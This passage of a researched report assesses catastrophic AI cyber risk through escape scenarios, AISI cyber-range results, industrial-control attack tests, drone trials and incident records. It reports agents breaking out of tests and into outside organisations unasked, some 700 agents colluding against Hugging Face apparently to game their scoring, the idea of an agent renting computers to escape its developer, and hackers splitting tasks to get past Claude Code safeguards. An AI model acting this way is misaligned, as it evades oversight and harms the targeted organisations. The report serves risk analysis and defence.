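An agent might escape that control by finding computers of its own. Aguirre, whose argument about drone swarms appears above, suggests in ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) that an agent could contact a company that rents out computing and move there, out of its developer's reach. It would then have to pay or steal, and the rental company could still shut it down. Defenders would therefore have more places to cut it off than with an older botnet, but they would have to know where to look.

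A more modest version of Amodei's claim, that an agent could do enormous harm without controlling most of the internet, is easier to believe. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. In 2024 a faulty update from one such supplier, a security company, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

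### From lost dollars to deaths

In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper explains that he and his colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Amodei's botnet would exceed that damage threshold a hundredfold, even if nobody were hurt, but would still cost less than a tenth of the 10 trillion dollars that Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind for a global catastrophe.

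A cyberattack could kill a million people only if it cut off essential services to a very large population for a long time. About 8 in every 1,000 people worldwide die each year, which gives a baseline for calculating how far the death rate would have to rise.

| People without services | Duration | Deaths expected anyway | Death rate needed for a million extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1 month | 33,000 | 31 times normal |
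| 50 million | 3 months | 100,000 | 11 times normal |
| 500 million | 1 month | 333,000 | 4 times normal |
| 500 million | 3 months | 1 million | Twice normal |

A month-long blackout of a large country would have to be extraordinarily deadly to reach that number. A three-month failure across several continents could reach it through spoiled medicine, dirty water and closed hospitals, without any single dramatic event. Nobody knows how the death rate would respond, so the figures are only a measure of how bad things would have to get.

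To be catastrophic, a cyberattack on infrastructure would have to meet several conditions at once. It would have to reach the systems that control pumps and generators, because losing office computers rarely interrupts the water supply. The disruption would have to outlast fuel for backup generators and stocks of food and drugs, and affect so many places at once that neighbouring regions couldn't send help. An attacker might kill more directly by causing an explosion at a chemical plant, but each explosion would harm only the people nearby.

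People who have worked on national cyber defence usually describe something smaller. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that "the big one" might black out a major city or several cities in the American Midwest. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the worst reasonable scenario is an accident in which an attack partly run by AI gets out of control and behaves like a far more powerful WannaCry or NotPetya. According to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian account of a November 2026 Financial Times article, he pictures ambulances turned away and shops unable to take payments. People would die in that scenario, but probably fewer than a million.

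### Why political scientists doubted cyberwar

Scholars of conflict were sceptical of cyber catastrophe long before AI agents existed. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid argued that an act of war has to be violent, serve a purpose and have a political aim, and that no cyberattack on record met all three conditions. He classed cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Like Chin, he stressed that code harms people only indirectly. But his definition of war doesn't measure how many people might die, since an accidental blackout in winter could kill thousands without being an act of war.

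Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that cyberattacks support conventional military power but can't replace it. Victims repair their systems, so the damage is usually temporary, and a government that cuts off a rival's electricity achieves little unless it uses the outage to invade or to force a concession. Threats also work poorly, because describing the weapon helps the victim to block it. This argument is a serious problem for the idea that weak states would use a cyber agent as a substitute for nuclear deterrence.

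Governments also hold back because they fear retaliation. Paul Nakasone, a former head of U.S. Cyber Command, told Axios that the United States would not necessarily limit its response to cyberspace. Criminals want money, and Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that hurting people is bad for their business. But neither motive restrains an agent that has escaped its owner. Nakasone raised the possibility that a state hiding in another country's food or water systems could lose control of an AI agent there and accidentally cause an outage.

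Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) bears most directly on such accidents. It argues that attackers want speed, intensity and control, but that increasing any one tends to reduce the other two. An attacker must learn how somebody else's system behaves without being noticed. Rushing leaves less time to learn, and a more destructive attack is harder to hide and to confine to its target. Maschmeyer examined five major Russian operations against Ukraine and found that this trade-off limited the strategic value of each. In 2015, for example, hackers spent months preparing an attack on the power grid, but Ukrainian engineers restored the supply within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

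In Dubber and Lazar's scenario, control has already been lost. Maschmeyer's trade-off doesn't rule that out, because his theory allows for an attack that is fast, intense and uncontrolled, and he regarded NotPetya as an example. His theory does give governments a reason not to release such an agent, which weakens the premise that they will hurry to do so. It also implies that an intense attack requires detailed knowledge of each target, which an agent spreading quickly through thousands of networks would have little time to acquire.

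That last constraint has weakened, however. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, which protects industrial control systems, said at a briefing reported in HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも* that until about 2021 infrastructure varied so much between countries and industries that attackers had to design each physical attack separately. A substation in Washington had different equipment from one in Tokyo. Ten times the damage therefore took roughly ten times the preparation, the same limit Aguirre described for soldiers. According to Dragos' *frontier ai in ot defense*, the first reusable toolkit for attacking industrial control systems appeared in 2021, and attackers now use AI to speed up the work.

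The sceptics also point to recovery. Dubber and Lazar agree that manual controls and paper records could keep essential services going. They recommend both, but say operators often lack them because of the cost. If governments followed this advice, even an agent that remained on the internet indefinitely could find it hard to kill many people. Some of this capacity already exists. Blaze Media's *Now that everything is computer* (2026), an opinion column, says that workers usually return to manual operation when an attack hits a facility such as a waterworks. This works for a town with trained staff on site, but it is much harder when the same few specialists have to restore hundreds of plants. POWER's *minutes to exploit months to recover* advises operators to save known-safe settings in advance so that they have something to restore.

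### What the AI agents of 2026 have changed

The premise about feasibility has gained the most support. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar thought agents were weakest at acting on a goal inside a target's network. A year later, agents that companies were testing had broken into outside organisations without anyone asking them to. The Harvard Gazette reports that agents from four AI developers have breached hundreds of corporate and government systems. Even AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, written by longtime critics of catastrophe arguments, now calls cyber offence an urgent risk because agents can carry it out by themselves.

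Agents may also find it easier to discover new flaws to exploit when old ones are fixed. Adevărul reports that in August 2026 American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, and that some of those flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. Security staff nicknamed the following October "Black October" because AI was uncovering flaws faster than many of them could make repairs, according to Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe*. Defenders can use the same ability to search their own programs first. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says he expects that within ten years developers will fix such bugs before releasing a product. The risk is greatest until then, and for old equipment that nobody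 updates.

The claim that nobody could contain an escaped agent has much less support. AI as Normal Technology describes the rogue agents of 2026 as "incompetent at hiding their traces" and far from causing serious harm. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ETV Bharat that the test environments had extremely lax security, so the escapes are weaker evidence of the agents' skill than the headlines suggested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of human control. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quoted by Rai in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, thinks today's systems can't do damage on the scale people fear, but he warned that major incidents could come as early as 2027.

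AI has brought hackers only a little closer to causing physical harm through intrusions. In an attack on Mexican government bodies, hackers used Claude, which identified on its own that one machine at a water utility offered a route towards the control systems. The attempt to reach those systems failed, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, and the models invented no new way of attacking industrial equipment. On the premise about governments, these incidents provide little evidence of what armies are building, because they involved companies and human hackers.

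### Robert Lee's complaint about distraction

Lee thinks the catastrophe scenarios draw attention away from attacks that are already happening. In the Financial Times article, as Adevărul retells it, he says the situation is not as bad as people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. He worries about human attackers who use AI to do more of what they already do. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, another account of the article, describes him as one of many security specialists who hold this view. A Washington Post article summarised in enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* makes the same point. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI on risk, dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) and says they help AI companies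 recruit.

Lee agrees with Amodei that people will die, though for different reasons, and considers it safe to predict deaths from attacks on industrial systems. He thinks defenders could win but expects that they won't. Lee sells protection for those systems, so he has a commercial interest in directing attention to them. Amodei has a commercial interest too, because his warnings make his company's products sound powerful.

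The figures in the same article support Lee's account of the present. Charl van der Walt's team at Orange Cyberdefense counted about 7,500 cases of cyber extortion in the first nine months of 2026, and he found none that AI had run from start to finish. But the lack of such cases so far is weak evidence about a technology that changes every few months, and Dubber and Lazar were writing about the next few years.

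How much concerns about criminal gangs and escaped agents compete for attention depends on the remedy. Separating a waterworks' control system from the internet and training staff to run it by hand would protect it from a criminal gang, a foreign army or an escaped agent. Lee wants nearly the same measures of this kind as Dubber and Lazar. Slowing the development of new models, as Amodei proposes, might make a runaway swarm of agents less likely, but it would not stop gangs from using models they have already downloaded.

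## Controlled tests of AI hacking and of autonomous weapons

Dubber and Lazar's argument depends on how far an AI agent can get through other people's networks by itself, which researchers can measure on simulated computers without harming anyone. Aguirre's depends on what share of the drones in a swarm would find and kill someone, which is much harder to test safely. The tests of AI hacking are therefore recent, frequent and detailed, while the best-known trials of autonomous weapons are single demonstrations.

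### How testers measure hacking ability

Many of the public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simplest tests are isolated tasks, in which a model must find a weakness in one system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The 18 easiest require a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the 8 hardest typically require at least ten years of experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

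A model can do well on isolated tasks and still fail at a real break-in, which requires completing dozens of steps in order across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours, so these estimates of human time are rough.

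AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, here 80 percent. AISI assigns each isolated task a length, the time a human expert would need, then runs the models on all the tasks and works out how long a task can be before a model's chance of success drops below 80 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model with that time horizon will still fail at some shorter tasks and succeed at some longer ones, because AI struggles with some things that people find easy.

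### The 32-step range

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8 with the same limit of 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Raising the limit to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, so an attacker can get further by paying for more computing, without knowing more about hacking.

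In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3.

Luck may explain part of the improvement, because ten attempts is a small sample. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 11 to 60 percent, and one that finishes 6 of 10 could have a rate from about 31 to 83 percent. But the newer version also solved a second range that no model had solved before, so luck is less likely to explain all of the improvement.

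Small gains in reliability have a large effect on a long attack. If every step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, then:

chance of finishing = (chance of completing each step)³²

A model would have to complete 96.3 percent of steps to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4 percent to finish 6 in 10. At that higher rate, it would finish a 100-step attack about one time in five. The formula is too simple, because some steps are harder than others and a model can often retry after a failure. But it explains how models could go from completing a few steps to completing a whole attack in under two years.

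The success rate an attacker needs depends on the target. An attacker with a 30 percent chance of breaking into each of ten similar companies has a 97 percent chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. An attacker who wants to break into one particular power company may get only one attempt before its staff notice.

### How quickly the time horizon is growing

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The difference is large over a year:

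growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows 2.8-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold. A 16-minute horizon would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

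The human times are uncertain too, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model from before Mythos Preview is left out. AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from software tasks set by METR, a research non-profit. This is good evidence of rapid progress, but only on tasks where nobody is defending the system.

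### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security than the 32-step range, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the designers spent five months on the range and that a model solved it the first time they used it.

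GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut another short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

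Several features of the test helped the models. A setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security staff responded to the intrusion, and AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections that didn't work in the simulation. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

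AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better tools or a human guiding the model could improve it. That is reasonable for networks like this one, but the models could succeed less often against real companies, which have people watching for intruders.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's security design, drew a similar distinction. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company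 networks by themselves.

Criminals can't easily use OpenAI's models in the form that AISI tested, but they may soon have something similar, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027, but AISI says its comparison can't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

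Irregular, another tester, found a smaller difference between OpenAI's old and new models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy and hard challenges, which suggests that the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for AI. Irregular's results also suggest that Zero Energy makes the gap between the models look too wide, because a model that almost finishes a range scores the same as one that barely starts.

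### Tests on industrial equipment

Tests on industrial control systems matter more for judging catastrophic risk than tests on office networks. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on such a system. Models released up to February 2026 completed at most three steps. Mythos Preview also failed to finish the range in April, but it got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so the result was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. In May, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

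In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of AI attacks on power and water systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of ten models produced successful attack plans in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Frenos gave each model a description of the target, the access it already had, the actions available and the goal, and asked it to plan a sequence of steps without carrying them out. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that researchers then checked whether the plan would reach the goal in a simulation.

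| Models tested | Share of plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best U.S. open-weight model | 5.2% |

The study included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, or about 250 per model if Frenos divided them evenly, so chance can't explain gaps this wide. But because Frenos did not name the models, outsiders can't repeat the test and can't easily tell whether a low-scoring model lacked the skill or refused to help.

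Even the successful models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they didn't have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Frenos stressed that the study did not show that AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. Because the test was closer to a planning exercise than to an attack on a real plant, it is much stronger evidence that AI could save a skilled attacker time in preparation than that AI could cause a blackout.

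A test by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, came closer to real conditions. Its laboratory in Virginia contains hundreds of devices arranged like a factory, including real industrial controllers and a robotic arm. The models received almost no information about the network, yet they achieved all eight of the firm's objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In the last test, a model took control of the arm and moved it. One run went from the edge of the network to the control systems in just over 16 minutes.

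The laboratory's defences slowed the models but did not stop them. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models also had to wait for a person's approval before taking any physical action. They mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but they finished in one run what used to take several specialists days. This supports the view that AI removes some of the labour that used to limit attacks on infrastructure. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar finding, that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on the controllers that water utilities use.

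Frenos sells security for industrial systems and Booz Allen sells security services, so both benefit if operators feel threatened. Their results may still be correct, but AISI's deserve more weight because AISI has nothing to sell.

### What the cyber tests leave out

| Test | What the models faced | Best result | Main difference from a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A simulated company network | 6 of 10 attempts | Weak security and no defenders |
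| Cooling Tower | A simulated industrial system | 3 of 10 attempts | No defenders |
| Zero Energy | A simulated network with strong security | 12 of 12 attempts | No security staff, and extra access by mistake |
| Frenos study | Descriptions of industrial systems | 92.9% of plans | The researchers supplied the target and the access |
| Booz Allen laboratory | Real factory equipment | 8 of 8 objectives | An isolated laboratory that supplied nobody |

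The most important omission is human defenders. On AISI's earlier ranges a model could set off any number of alarms without penalty. In a real company, staff might disconnect the affected machines after the first alarm. They would have time to do so during a 15-hour attack, but a 16-minute attack would leave too little time unless the defences also responded automatically.

None of the tests measured what would happen to the people who depend on a plant. Many plants have safety devices that work without software, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, so a model can send a dangerous command without causing harm. The tests also don't show how long a real operator would take to restore service.

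Real attackers also risk prison or retaliation, while a test on a range carries no such risk and the tester can reset the computers afterwards. Money is less of an obstacle. Zero Energy cost $168 per run, so a thousand runs would cost $168,000, less than 0.5% of Aguirre's estimate of the cost of killing 100,000 people with drones. But breaking into a thousand networks would fall far short of keeping a thousand power stations shut.

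Other omissions make the models look weaker than they are. AISI's tests measure an agent working alone, so they don't show how much further a human expert could get with the same model. Frenos also used a simple setup, and one of its founders thinks better tools would have raised the scores.

### Trials of target recognition, swarms and flight

The software in an autonomous weapon has to recognise targets in conditions it was not trained for. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the U.S. Air Force described an experiment, reported by Defense One, in which a program did this poorly. Engineers had developed the program to find a missile in images taken at a slant. When they gave it images from a different sensor, taken from almost directly overhead and showing several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence estimate was 90 percent. An operator who trusted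 that estimate would have approved many wrong targets, and an autonomous weapon would have attacked them without human approval.

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, help explain such failures. Developers commonly split one dataset at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other. The software scores well because the test images resemble the training images. Its accuracy then falls as a war changes what the sensors see, for example when soldiers switch uniforms.

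Colijn and Podar go further, arguing that even rigorous testing can't make these weapons predictable, because testers can't measure behaviour they haven't thought of. They illustrate this with invented scenarios, such as a weapon that mistakes fireworks for gunfire, and report no trials of their own. Their argument is a good reason to retest a weapon whenever conditions change, but it doesn't show how often weapons would fail. The same argument applies to AI cyber agents, which may behave differently on a real network than on a test network.

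People can also fool the software on purpose. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre, the former Army Ranger who criticised *Slaughterbots*, describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching Marines, then asked eight Marines to reach it unnoticed. All eight succeeded, including two who hid under a cardboard box and one who disguised himself as a small tree. The system was a detector, not a weapon, and later software may be harder to fool, but civilians under attack would also have reason to try to avoid detection.

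Swarm demonstrations have tested coordination more than killing. In October 2016, three U.S. Navy jets released 103 small drones called Perdix over California. The Pentagon said the drones made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation without a fixed plan. Raytheon, an arms manufacturer, later reported that one person had controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones in a DARPA exercise. That supports Aguirre's claim that a single person could direct a large attack. However, his example involves 200,000 drones, about 1,500 times the number of real drones that Raytheon's operator controlled. Light shows fly thousands of drones at once, but those drones follow set routes and don't have to find anything.

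Autonomous flight has produced the most striking results against human opponents. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated combat. The simulator gave the software its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can measure perfectly, and the software took head-on shots that safety rules forbid in training.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to real aircraft. In September 2023, software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024, after 21 test flights, and said the safety pilots aboard the X-62A had not needed to take over during them. Officials declined to say which side won. The flights showed that software can control a fighter safely at close range, but neither aircraft fired a weapon.

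These trials bear only indirectly on mass killing. An army needs weapons that can tell soldiers from civilians, so a program that is right 25 percent of the time is dangerous to use and unlawful in many situations. Poor target recognition makes accidents more likely, but it doesn't make a massacre much harder, because someone who wants to kill everyone in a city doesn't need to tell the two apart. None of these trials measured the success rate that Aguirre assumed for his drones.

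### Why there are more public tests of hacking

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in two years, although not all of that work concerned hacking. The American and British institutes also assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together and published the results in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Repeated tests of this kind let researchers compare successive models and calculate a trend. Researchers could not calculate a trend from the weapon trials above because each trial measured something different.

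Developers have reasons besides public service to publish cyber tests of their own models. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to protect important software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on various cyber tests, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports. AISI's results support the sceptics on that comparison, since GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step range as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, but the existence of a second model with the same ability doesn't reduce the danger.

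Cost and safety explain much of the difference in published evidence. Testers can repeat Zero Energy for a few hundred dollars and then reset the machines. A realistic test of an armed swarm would need thousands of drones, live explosives and targets that behave like frightened people. The effects of publishing results also differ. When AISI shows that models can break into a certain kind of network, companies can improve their own networks. If an army admitted that its software couldn't recognise tanks in snow, its enemies would know when to attack, so armies have a reason to hide failures. Manufacturers also have a reason to advertise successes.

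The same secrecy applies to the military cyber agents that Dubber and Lazar fear. The public tests cover commercial models, and a military agent could be better or worse. The imbalance in published tests is therefore largely between commercial software and military technology, so counting them can't show whether cyberattacks or autonomous weapons are the greater danger. The lack of published trials leaves the risk from swarms uncertain but doesn't make it small.

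## Recorded harm from cyberattacks and from drones

Drones have killed tens of thousands of people in recent wars, while the best estimates of deaths from cyberattacks are in the dozens. But this gap is a poor measure of the harm AI has caused, because human pilots chose the targets of most of those drones, and the costliest cyberattacks happened before modern AI existed.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

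In May 2017 WannaCry, which Western governments blame on North Korea, locked computers in more than 150 countries. The usual estimate of its damage is $4 billion, though some reach $8 billion. In June NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine's banks and energy companies, spread far beyond its target and did about $10 billion in damage, according to Adevărul. Neither program used AI, and each copied itself by fixed rules, using a tool leaked by the Shadow Brokers.

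Both totals are rough. The NotPetya figure comes from the White House. In a 2018 Wired article about the attack, Andy Greenberg listed losses at six large companies that add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the total is an estimate of losses elsewhere.

WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (2019), by Saira Ghafur and colleagues at Imperial College London, found no increase in deaths. But the disruption lasted only about a week, so a small increase would have been hard to detect.

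### Deaths linked to ransomware in hospitals

Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best evidence that such attacks kill people. It matches a database of attacks on American hospitals with records from Medicare, the government insurance that mostly covers people over 65. It compares hospitals under attack with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, which were presumably about as vulnerable but still working normally.

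In the first week of a ransomware attack on a hospital, patient numbers fell by 17 to 24 percent, and they recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). SecureWorld (2024) describes this as an increase from about three deaths per 100 patients to four. Counting only patients already in hospital avoids a misleading comparison, because a hospital under attack turns ambulances away and the people it still admits may be sicker than usual.

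The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. At one extra death per 100 patients, that many deaths would occur among roughly 4,200 to 6,700 people. The total is low because few patients were in a hospital when it was attacked, though the danger to each of them was considerable.

The estimate leaves out younger patients, people whose ambulances had to drive further, and patients at neighbouring hospitals. When ransomware hit a San Diego hospital group in 2021, patients went to other hospitals instead, and confirmed strokes at two nearby emergency departments more than doubled, according to a study by Christian Dameff and colleagues in JAMA Network Open. Still, at the rate in the Medicare study, attacks would have to hit hospitals treating 100 million patients to cause a million deaths, so hospital ransomware alone is very unlikely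 to cause a global catastrophe.

In one case, a hospital has linked a patient's death to a cyberattack. In June 2024 a criminal group called Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments and about 1,700 operations. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack. The hospital did not say that the patient would otherwise have lived. Public accounts of the attack do not mention AI.

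It can be difficult to establish that a cyberattack caused a death. In 2020 ransomware disabled Düsseldorf's university hospital, and a woman died after her ambulance had to take her to a hospital farther away. Prosecutors considered charging the hackers over her death but concluded that they could not show the delay had caused it.

### Two attacks in which AI did most of the work

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The hackers got past the tool's safeguards by splitting the job into innocent-looking tasks and by posing as a security company. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, although the model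 sometimes invented passwords.

Humans chose the targets of this AI-enabled cyberattack and, according to Anthropic, also made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The campaign was for espionage, and nobody reported deaths. Outsiders can't easily check the 80 to 90 percent figure, because Anthropic worked it out from its own records.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was much more autonomous. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face without being told to. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

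No human chose Hugging Face as the target, so this case comes closest to the escaped agents that Dubber and Lazar describe. The evidence of autonomy is unusually good because OpenAI had records of what its agents did and an outside organisation examined them. The attack is strong evidence that AI agents can escape a test and break into a company. It is much weaker evidence that they could keep essential services from working, because these agents were trying to do well on a test and did not shut down a power station or a waterworks.

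### Extortion and the growth in ordinary attacks

Criminal attacks have grown quickly, with little sign that AI is responsible. According to Adevărul, Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 extortion cases in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an increase of about 36 percent a year. The number of active groups rose from 33 to 114 over the same period. There were roughly 7,500 cases in the first nine months of 2026, and at that rate the full year would have 10,000, or 41 percent more than 2025. Growth has therefore been only slightly faster since capable AI agents appeared.

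None of the cases Orange analysed was fully automated, though AI could have written emails or code in many of them. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who helped stop WannaCry, says most attackers won't pay to find new software flaws while they can trick someone into giving them a password. For these criminals, AI mainly speeds up cheap, familiar methods.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". But Eastern Eye reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks criminals are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028.

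Defenders' use of AI has also contributed to disruption, which a count of attacks would miss. AI tools now find so many software flaws that companies have to rush out fixes, and American officials have linked this rush to several recent outages, including one that affected air traffic.

### The refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers turned up the temperature in refrigerators at about 700 sites in France, mostly supermarkets. At least 15 fires broke out. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques* reports that food losses came to tens of millions of euros and that the hackers also reached equipment at small hydroelectric plants, with moderate consequences.

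The loss estimate is plausible but uncertain. If the total was 30 million euros, the average site lost about 43,000 euros. The manager of one Normandy supermarket threw away 3,000 euros' worth of food, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. At that rate the total would have been 2.1 million euros, though larger stores may have lost far more. Attacks on two British retailers in 2025, apparently for extortion, did more financial damage. They reduced sales at the Co-op by more than £200 million and profits at Marks & Spencer by an estimated £300 million.

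A second wave on 2 November hit more than 100 sites in other European countries. It also reached three French cold stores for blood plasma, where alarms alerted on-site staff in time to move or protect everything. ETV Bharat's *Cyberattack Hits French Blood Bank Site But No Blood Products Were Compromised* (2026) reports that no plasma was lost and nobody's health suffered.
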